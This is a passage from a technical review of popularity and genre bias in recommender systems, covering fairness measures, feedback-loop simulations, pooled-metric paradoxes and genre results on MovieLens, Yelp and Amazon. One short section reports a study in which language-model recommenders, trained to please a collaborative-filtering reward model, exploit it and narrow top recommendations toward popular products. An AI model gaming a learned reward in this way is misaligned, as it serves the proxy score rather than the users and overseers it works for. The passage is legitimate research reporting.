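They also added each measure to the training loss as a penalty. Penalising value unfairness reduced it to 0.245 and lowered the squared error from 0.317 to 0.130, so in this setting the fairer model was also more accurate. An older penalty, which pushes the average prediction for women towards the average for men, raised value unfairness to 0.697. The groups' tastes differ in this simulation, so their average predictions should differ too.

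For a test on real data, Yao and Huang chose five MovieLens genres with noticeable gender differences and kept users who had rated at least 50 of the films.

| | Romance | Action | Sci-fi | Musical | Crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 325 | 425 | 237 | 93 | 142 |
| Ratings per woman | 54.79 | 52.00 | 31.19 | 15.04 | 17.45 |
| Ratings per man | 36.97 | 82.97 | 50.46 | 10.83 | 23.90 |
| Women's average rating | 3.64 | 3.45 | 3.42 | 3.79 | 3.65 |
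| Men's average rating | 3.55 | 3.45 | 3.44 | 3.58 | 3.68 |

Women and men rate action films equally highly, but the average man has rated 60 per cent more of them. The average woman has rated more musicals than the average man and gives them higher ratings. Even so, men probably supplied most of the ratings of musicals, because they outnumber women in the data. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) counts 4,331 men and 1,709 women in MovieLens 1M. If the same ratio holds among the users Yao and Huang kept, men supplied about 65 per cent of the ratings of musicals and 63 per cent of those of romance films. A model that relies on a musical's average rating would then rely mostly on the opinions of men, who like musicals less.

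Relative to the rating scale, the measured unfairness was smaller than in the simulation, but it was harder to remove. The penalty reduced value unfairness only from 0.234 to 0.223 stars. Some of the 0.234 must be noise, because the measure averages absolute differences, which can't cancel out. Even a perfectly fair model would score above zero when few women or men have rated a film. The test also covers only films that people chose to rate, while the simulation has a true value for every user-item pair.

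These measures compare women with men on the same item. If a model scored every musical half a star too low for everyone, all four measures would be zero, as in the second row of the invented table. Yao and Huang left fairness between groups of items to later work. *Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (2026) combines user groups and item groups by treating each gender-genre pair in MovieLens 1M as a separate cell.

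### Does feedback widen the gaps?

A recommender trains on what people have watched, which depends partly on what it recommended. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) gives the usual view that this loop intensifies every bias, making popular items more dominant and keeping obscure ones obscure.

Under the mean-filling formula, the loop could either reinforce the bias against less popular films or reduce it. If m stays at 3.5 and recommendations raise the good action film's audience from 20 to 30 per cent of users, its column average rises from 3.54 to 3.56, while the good documentary, with no new viewers, stays at 3.504. But if the system shows the documentary to people who like it as much as its first viewers did, and its audience grows to 5 per cent, the extra ratings raise its average to 3.52, closer to the average rating its viewers gave it.

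Mansoury and colleagues simulated 20 rounds of feedback on MovieLens 1M. In each round, users picked from their recommendations, favouring those ranked highest, and the system retrained on the updated data. Under BPR, the average popularity of the recommended films rose and fewer different films were recommended. Popularity bias seemed to grow faster with BPR than with the two simpler methods they tried. The mix of genres in users' histories moved away from its starting point, more for women than for men, and the two groups' mixes converged. Men supply three quarters of the ratings, and women's histories moved towards the original overall mix. Mansoury and colleagues stress that only the recorded histories changed, not the users' real preferences. They also offer a formal argument that popularity must keep rising, but it assumes that every round's recommendations are more popular than the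 existing data, which is most of the conclusion.

In more recent simulations, consumption also usually becomes more concentrated, but by very different amounts. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated two years of shopping on Amazon and listening on Last.fm, with monthly retraining. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items are consumed equally and approaches 1 when a few items account for all consumption. On Amazon, it generally rose as users relied more on recommendations, and BPR was among the three models with the sharpest increase. The largest rise, from 0.71 with no reliance to 0.95 with full reliance, came from a graph-based model called SpectralCF. On Last.fm, reliance made little difference. On both platforms, concentration grew more slowly over time, which suggests a ceiling.

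Barlacchi and colleagues also found that each person's consumption narrowed over time. This happened at every simulated level of reliance on the recommender, including zero, so the recommender can't have caused all of the narrowing.

Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, ran 50 rounds on four datasets. The average popularity of recommended items grew faster than the added data alone would explain, and much faster for BPR on Epinions, a sparse dataset from a review site. BPR's recommendations on Epinions could also become less fair over time, as measured by the difference between popular and unpopular items in recall, the share of the items a user would like that the system recommends. Other models were much more stable.

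Unlike these three studies, *Oh, Behave!* (Lesota, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) tracked whether a fixed group of items lost share over time, grouping music by the artist's country of origin. It simulated 100 rounds of recommendations for about 12,000 Last.fm users, whose histories initially contained 18 per cent music from their own country. The table shows the local share of recommendations after the last round, as a percentage change from that starting level.

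| Model | Difference in local share |
|---|---|
| Most popular tracks for everyone | −47.5% |
| NeuMF (a neural version of matrix factorisation) | −39.7% |
| MultiVAE (a neural model) | −21.2% |
| BPR | −6.6% |
| LightGCN | −3.5% (not significant) |
| ItemKNN (tracks similar to past ones) | +0.4% (not significant) |

Under BPR, the local share fell from 18 per cent to about 17, but it may then have been returning to its original level, as it may have been under ItemKNN, which would have narrowed the gap. Under NeuMF and MultiVAE, the local share kept falling, so the loop widened the gap.

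Popularity does not fully explain the pattern either. ItemKNN's recommendations stayed closest to the popularity mix of users' histories but departed furthest from their country mix. The average share of local tracks held steady, while individual users' shares shifted. Finnish users were among the worst affected, although Finland had more tracks in the data than the median country, and those tracks were about as popular as most.

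These results concern exposure and can't show whether under-valuation grows, because the simulated users have too few preferences of their own. In Holzleitner and colleagues' simulation, users pick any of 30 recommended items with equal probability and rate them all around 4. In Lesota and colleagues' simulation, users choose tracks based only on their place in the list. No simulated listener can like a track more than its score suggested, so the loop never produces the evidence that would correct an under-valued group. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, address this by using language models as the simulated shoppers, each with a profile based on a real purchase history. But they tested other kinds of recommender and again measured exposure.

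### Do users become indistinguishable?

If feedback made all users look alike to the model, niche genres would lose the personal taste that keeps them in anyone's list. Medepalli (2026), in *Between-User Collapse Under Popularity-Biased Feedback*, analyses when this happens under BPR. At each training step a user's embedding u becomes

(1 − ηγ)u + ηδ(v − v′)

where η is the step size, γ is the strength of weight decay, v and v′ are the embeddings of a chosen and an unchosen item, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the model orders the pair badly. Medepalli treats δ as constant and considers only users whose choices roughly follow overall popularity. Their expected step is the same, so popularity moves them all together without bringing them closer to one another. Two other forces set the distance between them. Decay pulls users together, and the random differences in which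 items they draw push them apart. With fixed item embeddings, the forces balance when

C = (ηδ²/2γ)·Q

Here C is the covariance of the user embeddings, which measures how spread out they are around their average, and Q is the covariance of the item differences v − v′.

Stronger decay therefore means less spread. Medepalli tested this on MovieLens 25M. With γ = 0.1 and fixed item embeddings, the variance among users fell by a factor of about 4.5 in a typical direction, but decay that strong ruins the recommendations. With a realistic γ of 0.0001 and a full feedback loop, the logarithm of the spread fell by 1.75 per cent over 50 rounds. If the loop began at the same spread as the fixed-item test, the variance among users fell by about 13 per cent in a typical direction. With random recommendations, the spread grew.

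Medepalli concludes that realistic settings are far from the collapse regime. They are far from the severe collapse at γ = 0.1, but with the reported values, the formula predicts that contraction begins at a γ of about 0.0003, only three times the realistic setting of 0.0001. The formula also predicts that users will spread out at 0.0001, but they moved closer together in the full loop, where item embeddings change too. Medepalli found the same kind of failure in a synthetic test and recommends using the formula only to detect strong collapse.

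Different users' recommendation lists became less alike, but this is less reassuring for genres than it sounds, because popular genres can gain on niche ones even while users stay distinct. By the third round, long-tail items had vanished from the lists completely, so the experiment could not detect any further harm to them. The theorem is also designed to subtract the movement that all users share, which is the part that raises popular items for everyone.

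### When niche users leave

Feedback can also change who supplies the data. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied about 410 million interactions on a commercial music service. Close to half of the users who mostly played niche music stopped using the service for at least 30 days, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular music. The logs alone don't show that poor recommendations drove them away.

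In Shashidhar and colleagues' mathematical model, good recommendations make a group visit more often and bad ones make it visit less. The niche group starts to drift away when the majority's share of users exceeds

a₂‖μ₂‖² / ( a₁⟨μ₁, μ₂⟩ + a₂‖μ₂‖² )

where a₁ and a₂ are the majority's and the niche group's visit rates, μ₁ and μ₂ are their average feature vectors, and the model measures lengths and inner products after rescaling the features. If the visit rates are equal and the inner product is half of ‖μ₂‖², the threshold is two thirds. It falls as the niche group visits less, so the process can feed itself. If the inner product is always negative, the system can tell the groups apart well enough to keep both. When documentary fans do leave, they take with them the ratings that could have corrected the genre's scores.

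### Passing scores to another model

Popularity bias can pass from one model to another without any users in between. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) describes language-model recommenders trained to produce recommendations that a collaborative-filtering model scores highly. In one set-up, the number of different products in first place on users' lists fell from 1,317 to 837 for beauty products and from 840 to 169 for sports goods. The products that lost first place were less popular than those that kept it. On the beauty data, the share of users whose held-out item appeared in their top ten fell only slightly, from 8.51 to 8.43 per cent.

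## Measuring exposure, recall and error by item group

A single ranked list can look unfair to documentaries by one measure and slightly generous to them by another. The invented list below ranks eight films for one user, who has not yet rated any of them and sees only the top four. The last column gives the stars this user would award each film, and four or more again counts as liking it.

| Place | Film | Popularity | Score | Rating |
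|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thriller | 900 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 2 | Thriller | 700 | 4.4 | 4 |
| 3 | Documentary | 100 | 4.2 | 4 |
| 4 | Thriller | 500 | 4.0 | 3 |
| 5 | Documentary | 60 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 6 | Thriller | 400 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 7 | Documentary | 40 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 8 | Documentary | 20 | 3.3 | 2 |

### Places at the top of the list

The simplest question is whether every genre's films have the same chance of reaching the top k places. Zhu and colleagues call their measure of this ranking-based statistical parity (RSP). For each group g, it starts from the probability

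P(g) = (top-k places held by items in g, over all users) / (user-item pairs in which the item is in g and the user has not interacted with it)

RSP is the standard deviation of these probabilities across the groups, divided by their mean. An RSP of zero means the groups have equal chances. In the example, three of the four thrillers and one of the four documentaries reach the top four, so the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, and RSP is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

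The formula does not account for what users like. A service with equal numbers of thriller fans and documentary fans could show each group only the genre it dislikes and still get a perfect score of zero.

Ranking-based equal opportunity (REO) is the same calculation restricted to items the user likes:

P(g, liked) = (liked items of g in the top k, over all users) / (all liked items of g, over all users)

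This is the group's recall. The user in the example likes three thrillers and two documentaries, and the top four includes two of those thrillers and one of those documentaries. Recall is therefore 0.67 for thrillers and 0.5 for documentaries, and REO is 0.14. The gap is much smaller than under RSP because the user likes more of the thrillers. However, REO depends heavily on the cut-off, because the five-star documentary in fifth place counts as a miss, just as it would in five-hundredth place.

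Both measures also reduce several genres to one number, which doesn't show which genre is favored. If the two genres are swapped throughout the example, RSP is still 0.5. The maximum RSP also depends on the number of groups, A. It is √(A − 1), reached when one group takes every place, which gives 1 for two genres and 2.24 for six. Zhu and colleagues ran tests with two, four and six groups, so a value of 0.4 is a more serious gap in their two-group tests than in the others.

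Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, finds that such problems are common. Researchers have proposed and adopted many fairness measures without working out which recommendations would get the best and worst scores, or whether the formula can divide by zero. REO divides by zero if no liked item from any group reaches the top k, or if users like nothing in one of the groups. A perfect score can also be impossible. If the user in the example saw three films instead of four, the two genres could not get equal numbers of places, and RSP could not fall below 0.33. Reporting each genre's probability next to the summary figure avoids much of the confusion.

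### Popularity lift

Popularity lift compares what people are recommended with what they already watch. For a group of users g,

PL(g) = ( GAP_q(g) − GAP_p(g) ) / GAP_p(g)

where GAP_p is the average popularity of the items in the users' histories and GAP_q is the average popularity of their recommendations. The groups here are groups of users, not of items. If the films in our user's history average 440 ratings, the top four, which average 550, give a lift of 0.25. On MovieLens, Kowald found that a factorisation model had a lift of 0.57 for the third of users least drawn to popular films and 0.22 for the third most drawn to them.

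A lift of zero can occur with any mix of genres. If a documentary with 500 ratings replaced the thriller in fourth place, documentaries would hold half the visible places and the lift would still be 0.25. Lift can help explain a genre gap, but it can't show that one exists.

Lift also works badly where people return to the same items. On Last.fm, Kowald's factorisation model had a lift of only 0.10 for the listeners least drawn to popular artists and 0.33 for those most drawn to them, although the first group had the larger prediction errors. Kowald attributes this to the formula counting each artist once, however often someone plays them. Suppose a listener has played one artist 95 times and five others once each, and that the first artist has 1,000 listeners and the others have 100 each. The listener's history averages 250 listeners per artist, but 955 per play. A recommendation list averaging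 600 has a lift of 1.4 by the first average and −0.37 by the second. Kowald suggests weighting artists by plays.

### Signed rating error

To find out whether the scores themselves are too low for a genre, the obvious calculation is the average error with its sign kept:

E(g) = average of ( score − rating ) over the rated user-item pairs whose item is in g

What matters is the difference between genres, since an equal error in every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

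In the example, the four thrillers have errors of −0.4, +0.4, +1.0 and −0.4, an average of +0.15. The documentaries have errors of +0.2, −1.2, +0.5 and +1.3, an average of +0.2. By this measure the model slightly favours documentaries, even though they get fewer places and have lower recall. The most important error is for the five-star documentary just below the cut-off, whose score is 1.2 stars too low. Two poor documentaries at the bottom of the list have scores that are too high, which cancels out that error in the average but doesn't make any documentary more likely to be seen.

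Errors within a group can cancel out and hide a complete failure in ranking. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* with a model that gives every item its group's average outcome. Suppose users click on 60 per cent of the thrillers they are offered and 40 per cent of the documentaries, and the model scores every thriller 0.6 and every documentary 0.4. Both genres then have a signed error of zero and a mean squared error of 0.24, and the scores are calibrated within each genre. Yet the model ranks every thriller above every documentary, including the documentaries people want. The matched-pair test of Korevaar and colleagues avoids part of the cancellation problem by comparing films with similar scores.

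Signed error also requires scores in the same units as the outcomes. It suits a model that predicts stars and is meaningless for BPR.

### Misordered pairs

Beutel and colleagues compare pairs of candidate items, one that a user clicked and one that the same user did not. Pairwise accuracy is the probability that the clicked item ranks higher, and the misordering rate is one minus that probability. They calculate pairwise accuracy separately for each group of clicked items, then split it by whether the unclicked item comes from the same group (intra-group) or a different one (inter-group).

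The split matters because very different mistakes can produce the same overall accuracy. Beutel and colleagues illustrate this with three A items and three B items. In one list, the order is A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3 and the user clicks A1. In another, the order is A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3 and the user clicks B1. Both times the clicked item is fourth, above two of the other five items, so overall accuracy is 2/5. But A1 ranks below two items from its own group and only one from the other, while B1 ranks below every A item and above every other B item.

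With liked films in place of clicked ones, the eight-film list gives these misordering rates:

| Liked films compared with | Liked documentaries | Liked thrillers |
|---|---|---|
| Films of the same genre the user does not like | 0 of 4 pairs | 1 of 3 pairs |
| Films of the other genre the user does not like | 1 of 2 pairs | 0 of 6 pairs |
| Both | 1 of 6 pairs | 1 of 9 pairs |

The model ranks the documentaries in the correct order relative to one another and never ranks a liked thriller below a documentary. Its one mistake against documentaries is ranking the five-star documentary below the three-star thriller. This is the clearest sign so far of a ranking problem, but the list is so short that the evidence is a single pair.

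Beutel and colleagues tested a large recommender at Google, a neural network that predicts clicks and what users do afterwards. In a small share of requests, they picked two candidate items at random and showed them in positions two and three, in random order. They chose the items at random so that the observed comparisons would not depend on the old recommender's choices, and randomized the order so that position would not bias the comparison. They also compared only clicks followed by similar engagement, so that clickbait would not count as a good recommendation.

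One study examined a sensitive subgroup making up about 0.2 per cent of items. Overall pairwise accuracy was 8.3 per cent higher for the other items than for the subgroup. The gap was 14.9 per cent for comparisons within groups and 35.6 per cent for comparisons between groups.

The intra-group figure was misleading. A small group contains many near-duplicates, which are hard to rank, and when Beutel and colleagues removed pairs of very similar items, they found no meaningful difference. A genre full of similar films could show the same false gap.

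A large inter-group gap shows that people who want a group's items are badly served, but not that the group's scores are too low on average. Users clicked the subgroup's items less often at most levels of engagement, and the model ranked those items above others at about the rate users preferred them. A model that has learned that a group is less popular, but can't predict well which users are exceptions, will rank the whole group lower and misorder items for those users. The 60-and-40 model above is the extreme case, with an accuracy of 100 per cent for clicked thrillers against documentaries and zero for clicked documentaries against thrillers.

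The measure also covers only the candidates that an earlier stage of the system has retrieved. If that stage never retrieves a documentary, no pair includes it.

### A gap that reverses when users are pooled

REO pools liked items from all users before comparing genres. Prost, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness*, show that pooling can reverse the answer. In their illustration, a group they colour orange ranks below the blue group for every user, yet its average position over all users is better, 4.3 against 4.7. This arrangement of eight places, with only the relevant items shown, gives those averages:

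| User | Places of blue items | Places of orange items | Blue average | Orange average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent user | 1 | 2, 3 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Casual user | 6, 7 | 8 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| Pooled | 1, 6, 7 | 2, 3, 8 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

Orange is 1.5 places worse for both users. It looks better in the pooled row because two of its three relevant items belong to the frequent user, whose relevant items the system ranks high.

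Prost and colleagues identify two properties of users that can distort a pooled comparison. Performance, the one that applies here, is how much better the system ranks a user's relevant items than the irrelevant ones. Competition is the number of items relevant to the same user, which compete because they can't all rank near the top.

Competition for places in the list can create a gap in recall between genres even with a perfect recommender. Suppose lists have ten places and there are two users. The first likes 16 thrillers and 4 documentaries, and the second likes 1 thriller and 4 documentaries. The system puts liked films first, in random order. The first user sees half of the films they like in each genre, and the second sees all of them. Each user's recall is the same for both genres, but pooled recall is 9/17, or 53 per cent, for thrillers and 6/8, or 75 per cent, for documentaries,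 and REO is 0.17.

Prost and colleagues also prove an exact decomposition. Let C₁(u) and C₀(u) be the numbers of items in the two groups that are relevant to user u, and let gap(u) be the difference in average exposure between them. Then

pooled gap = Σ [ Z × C₀(u)C₁(u) / (C₀(u) + C₁(u)) × gap(u) + ( C₁(u)/ΣC₁ − C₀(u)/ΣC₀ ) × N(u) × performance(u) ]

where the sums run over users, Z = 1/ΣC₁ + 1/ΣC₀, and N(u) is the share of the catalogue that is irrelevant to u. The part with gap(u) is unfairness within lists. The rest comes from the groups having different audiences, and it disappears if each user accounts for the same share of both groups' relevant items. For the orange and blue items, using position as the measure of exposure, the within-list part is +1.33 places and the audience part is −1.67. They add up to −0.33, the difference between 4.3 and 4.7 before rounding.

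Comparing items within each user's list would avoid the problem, but it requires at least one relevant item from each group for the same user. Live experiments seldom provide this, because a service typically promotes one random item and records whether the user liked it. Prost and colleagues instead reweight the observations so that the two audiences match. They choose user characteristics, such as activity or country, and calculate what share of each group's relevant items comes from each kind of user. Each observation then gets a weight equal to the target share divided by the actual share. In the example, giving frequent and casual users equal weight moves the orange average to (2.5 + 8)/2 = 5.25 and the blue average to (1 + 6.5)/2 = 3.75. The difference is 1.5 places, which is the true gap for each user.

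They tested the method in a simulation where they knew the true gap. Users and items had hidden taste vectors, about 20 per cent of items were relevant to a typical user, and a fixed bonus of 0.03 in the scores favoured one group. Across 160 settings of noise and of similarity within the group, the pooled gap missed the true one by 4.0 percentage points on average, and the reweighted estimate missed by 0.9. The test was favourable because the model that supplied the weights took the users' true taste vectors as input, while a real service has only proxies for taste.

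In pooled data from a real recommender, relevant items from one group had lower exposure. After Prost and colleagues matched users on a few characteristics, the same group had higher exposure. This reversal shows that the choice of comparison matters in practice, but it doesn't establish how well the matching worked, because the true within-user gap is unknown and they could not publish the sizes of the gaps they measured.

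Which gap to use depends on the complaint. A documentary maker loses viewers if the system serves documentary fans badly, even if it treats both genres alike within every list. The pooled gap includes that loss. The within-user gap is more relevant to whether a model ranks documentaries too low against other films, because ranking happens within each person's list.

### Who chose the test data

Zhu and colleagues split their ratings at random, with 60 per cent for training, 20 per cent for tuning and 20 per cent for testing. In their version of REO, an item is "liked" if it is in the user's test set. A documentary that the user would love but has not rated is not in the test set, so recommending it does not count as a hit.

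A random split also preserves the original data's popularity distribution in the test set. A film with 3,000 ratings contributes about 600 test cases, and one with 10 ratings contributes two. In a genre with one such popular film and 100 such obscure ones, a model that finds the popular film in half of its test cases and never finds the others has a recall of 300/800, or 37.5 per cent. That could match the recall of a mainstream genre and give an REO of zero, even though the model never recommends 100 of the genre's 101 films to anyone who would like them.

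Self-selection affects signed error too. Suppose people who choose to watch a documentary give it 3.9 stars on average, while a typical user would give it 3.2. A model that predicts 3.6 for everyone is 0.3 too low on the ratings in the dataset and 0.4 too high for the typical user. Raising the prediction to fit the dataset would make the model worse for most people. Showing users random pairs of items, as Beutel and colleagues did, reduces the problem, but only the operator of a live service can run that experiment.

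Which films a model ranks can matter as much as which ratings are hidden from it. Daniil (2026), in *Bias in book recommendation*, reran three studies of popularity bias, on films, music and books, which had reached different conclusions. In the music study, the model ranked only the items in each user's test set. In the film study, it ranked everything the user had not rated in the training data. Daniil applied both procedures to non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows no negative numbers in its embeddings, on MovieLens 1M. The correlation between a film's popularity and how often the model recommended it was 0.80 with the music study's procedure and −0.05 with the film study's.

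The high figure is mostly a result of the test procedure. If a user has eight films in the test set and the list has ten places, all eight go on the list whatever the model predicts. Popular films are in more users' test sets, so they get more recommendations. Across 11 models, the average correlation was 0.85 with this procedure and 0.28 with the other. This procedure would also hide genre gaps, because when every test film makes the list, recall is 100 per cent for every genre and REO is zero. Kowald and two colleagues conducted the music study. The popularity lifts quoted earlier may partly reflect the same choice of procedure.

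Excluding already-rated items from the ranking also affects the measured correlation. For a model that recommends music similar to what a listener already plays, Daniil found a correlation of 0.56 on Last.fm data when familiar artists could reappear and −0.02 when they could not. Many people already know the popular artists, so excluding familiar ones removes popular artists from a large share of lists.

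### The same model in different software

Even with the same test procedure, two implementations of one model can produce different popularity bias. Daniil compared matrix factorisation for star ratings in two widely used research libraries, Cornac and LensKit, on MovieLens 1M. With the user and item offsets switched off, their typical errors were almost identical, at 0.856 and 0.860 stars, but the popularity lift was +0.35 in Cornac and −0.14 in LensKit. Switching the offsets on moved LensKit's lift to +0.08 and barely changed Cornac's. Cornac fits the embeddings by gradient descent, while LensKit alternately solves for the users and the items, which may explain some of the difference. Readers can't predict the direction of the bias from a paper that reports only "matrix factorisation" and its rating error.

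Daniil, Slokom and colleagues (2024), in *On the challenges of studying bias in Recommender Systems*, examined a simpler method, UserKNN, which predicts a rating from the ratings of similar users. They took a sample of data from the Book-Crossing site, kept the record of who had rated which book, and replaced the ratings with invented ones. This let them control whether popular books were also well liked. They made five datasets this way and ran five configurations of UserKNN on each.

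In one dataset the ratings were random, so there were no tastes to learn. The popularity lift was −0.13 when a prediction required a rating from only one similar user, and +0.65 when it required ratings from two. An obscure book often has only one rater among a person's neighbours, and if that rater happened to give it a ten, the book could go to the top of the list. Requiring two raters removes many such books, and more popular ones replace them.

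In another dataset, users gave popular books low ratings. When the program used only neighbours with similar tastes, the lift was −0.36, and popular books were recommended less often, as they should be. When it also used people with opposite tastes and counted their dislikes as recommendations, the lift was +1.87. Neither library let users change all of the relevant settings, so two researchers who each accept the defaults could report opposite findings about the same method.

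These experiments measured popularity rather than genre, but a genre gap that arises from popularity could change with the same settings. Daniil and colleagues recommend that researchers describe how ratings relate to popularity in their data and repeat the measurement with several configurations, as they already do with several data splits.

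## Which genres and other groups factorisation models favour

In work first published in 2020, Zhu and colleagues found that when BPR was run on MovieLens 1M, a science-fiction film was almost four times as likely as a horror film to reach a user's top five. Their figures are old, but they cover films, restaurants and shop products with the same model.

### Films, restaurants and products under BPR

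Zhu and colleagues kept the MovieLens films in six genres, which left 1,481 films, 6,036 users and 526,490 ratings, and trained BPR with 20-dimensional embeddings. A film with two of these genre labels counts in both genres. The table gives the average number of ratings per film, the chance that a film new to the user reaches the top five, and the top-five recall.

| Genre | Ratings per film | Top-five chance | Top-five recall |
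|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | 580 | 0.00654 | 0.095 |
| Adventure | 485 | 0.00516 | 0.089 |
| Crime | 412 | 0.00456 | 0.075 |
| Romance | 330 | 0.00327 | 0.064 |
| Children's | 291 | 0.00251 | 0.059 |
| Horror | 231 | 0.00176 | 0.054 |

If every film had the same chance of being recommended, that chance would be about 0.0035, because a typical user's five recommendations are drawn from the roughly 1,430 films they have not rated in the training data. Science fiction films have nearly twice that chance and horror films have half. Recall is low partly because a typical user has about 17 films in the test set, and five recommendations can include at most five of them.

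The genres are in the same order in all three columns, but the gaps differ in size. A science-fiction film has 2.5 times as many ratings as a horror film, 3.7 times the chance of being recommended and 1.8 times the recall. Under BPR, exposure therefore differs more between genres than rating counts do, while recall of the films people went on to rate differs less.

Zhu and colleagues measure the spread across genres as the standard deviation divided by the mean. It is 0.334 for ratings per film and 0.406 for the chance of reaching the top 15, so they conclude that BPR can amplify an imbalance in the data. However, they divide the sum of squared deviations by five for the first figure and by six for the second. Dividing by six for both lowers the first figure to 0.305, which makes the amplification larger than they report.

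Recalculated the same way, the value rises from 0.152 to 0.252 for four cuisines on the review site Yelp, and from 0.387 to 0.415 for four kinds of product on Amazon. The published Amazon figures would instead suggest a slight fall, from 0.44 to 0.415.

This amplification does not prove that the scores are wrong. A recommendation list includes only the highest-scoring films, so a genre that appeals to a user somewhat more than another can take far more of the places, as it did for Steck's romance fan. The figures also reflect which films people rate, even with few stars, rather than which they enjoy. The recall gap is stronger evidence of poor recommendations, but it is calculated across all users, so part of it may come from differences between the genres' audiences.

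On Yelp, the order again follows popularity. New American restaurants, with 57 reviews each, have a top-five chance of 0.00154 and a recall of 0.063. For Chinese restaurants, with 37 reviews each, the figures are 0.00072 and 0.034. Japanese and Italian restaurants fall in between on every measure.

Zhu and colleagues add that the unfairness is greater in shorter lists, which matters because people look mostly at the top. Their recall figures support this on all three datasets, but their exposure figures support it less well. On MovieLens the spread in exposure barely changes, from 0.406 for the top 15 to 0.411 for the top five, and on Amazon it falls from 0.415 to 0.400.

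### Pet products and office products

The Amazon results break the link between popularity and exposure.

| Product group | Purchases per item | Top-five chance | Top-15 chance | Top-five recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery | 66.3 | 0.00283 | 0.00869 | 0.039 |
| Office | 42.4 | 0.00165 | 0.00506 | 0.012 |
| Pet | 31.4 | 0.00185 | 0.00501 | 0.048 |
| Tools | 24.4 | 0.00082 | 0.00250 | 0.006 |

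Pet products have about a quarter fewer purchases per item than office products, yet they reach the top five slightly more often. Office products move slightly ahead only in the top 15. Recall for pet products is four times that for office products and higher even than for groceries, which have twice as many purchases per item. Tools have nearly four fifths as many purchases per item as pet products, but only about a ninth of the recall.

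A likely reason is that pet owners are easy to recognise from what they buy. Zhu and colleagues note, in another context, that few of the Amazon users bought from more than one product group. Someone who buys dog food will probably buy more pet products, and the model can learn which ones from other dog owners' purchases. Two people who buy printer paper may have little else in common. In terms of layers, pet owners could form a compact block that a small model keeps, while office buyers would be too scattered to form one. Nobody tested this explanation on the Amazon data, but the figures do show that the models don't always favour the group with more feedback per item.

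### Action and romance

Exposure figures for a whole catalogue can't show whether a model exaggerates what its users already like. Lin, Mobasher and colleagues (2019), in *Crank up the volume*, looked at that question by comparing the genre mix of recommendations with the genre mix of the same users' ratings. Their measure, bias disparity, is the relative change in a genre's share:

(share in recommendations − share in ratings) / share in ratings

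If action makes up 72 per cent of a group's ratings and 50 per cent of its recommendations, the disparity is (0.50 − 0.72)/0.72 = −0.31.

One sample from MovieLens 1M contained 468 action films and 436 romance films, with ratings from 981 men and 278 women who had each rated at least 90 of them. Action films made up 72 per cent of the men's ratings and 50 per cent of the women's. Because most of the raters were men, the overall share was 67.5 per cent.

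Neighbourhood methods, which rely on similar users or similar films, raised action's share for both sexes. Women with a balanced taste received lists tilted towards action, probably because most of their nearest neighbours were men. The factorisation models did not follow suit:

- BiasedMF, a star-rating model with offsets for users and films, moved men's lists to about half action and left women's about where they were.
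- SVD++, which also takes account of which films a user has rated, showed a similar pattern.
- WRMF, a factorisation method designed for implicit data, kept the overall share of action close to the original. It raised the share slightly for men and lowered it slightly for women, so the sexes moved a little further apart.

BiasedMF and SVD++ ranked films poorly, so their balanced lists should not count in their favour. Their NDCGs were 0.200 and 0.167, compared with 0.480 for simply recommending the most popular films. Of the 904 films, 468 are action films, so a random list would be about 52 per cent action. A model that does little better than chance at guessing what people watch will therefore produce balanced lists whatever a user's tastes.

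Lin, Mobasher and colleagues found that tuning the models for better accuracy left the pattern unchanged, which is some evidence against this explanation. The test also puts star-rating models at a disadvantage, because it measures how well models predict which films people rated rather than how highly they rated them.

BPR had the best NDCG, at 0.616, and stayed fairly close to users' own genre mix. Its absolute disparities for the two genres add up to 0.29 for women and 0.68 for men, compared with 1.23 and 2.66 for BiasedMF. BPR's total for women was the smallest of the eight methods compared.

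Ten of the men had rated no romance films. BPR, WRMF and the user-based neighbourhood method recommended only action films to them, while BiasedMF and SVD++ also recommended romance. Whether the romance recommendations are a fault depends on whether these men would have enjoyed the films, which their ratings can't show.

A second experiment compared crime with science fiction, for which men and women had almost the same preferences, about 30 per cent crime and 70 per cent science fiction. Neighbourhood methods again amplified the preference for science fiction, BiasedMF and SVD++ weakened it, and WRMF kept it about the same. The details of this experiment are less reliable because the published counts are inconsistent. The 1,594 users gave 37,897 ratings, an average of 24 each, although every user supposedly had at least 50.

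Matrix factorisation can also strengthen a preference. Lin, Mobasher and colleagues cite earlier research on the gender of book authors, in which it strengthened the bias in readers' histories more than neighbourhood methods did. The effect depends on what the model predicts and on the catalogue, so knowing only that a recommender uses matrix factorisation is not enough to predict whether it will favour a particular genre.

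### Niche tastes and niche genres

A genre can also do badly because the people who like it are hard to recommend for. Kowald, Mayr and colleagues (2023) looked for genres that might explain why users with niche tastes get worse recommendations in *A Study on Accuracy, Miscalibration, and Popularity Bias in Recommendations*. They tested five methods, including non-negative matrix factorisation, on music, films and anime. They split users into thirds by taste for popular items, as in Kowald's later paper, and counted the top fifth of the catalogue as popular.

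Kowald republished the study's figures on rating error and popularity lift in 2025, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence. The 2023 version also includes the results below for the factorisation model. Genre mismatch is Steck's Kullback-Leibler measure, and precision is the share of recommended films that the user rated above average.

| Users | Genre mismatch, films | Precision, films | Recall, films | Genre mismatch, anime |
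|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least drawn to popular items | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Middle third | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Most drawn to popular items | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.63 |

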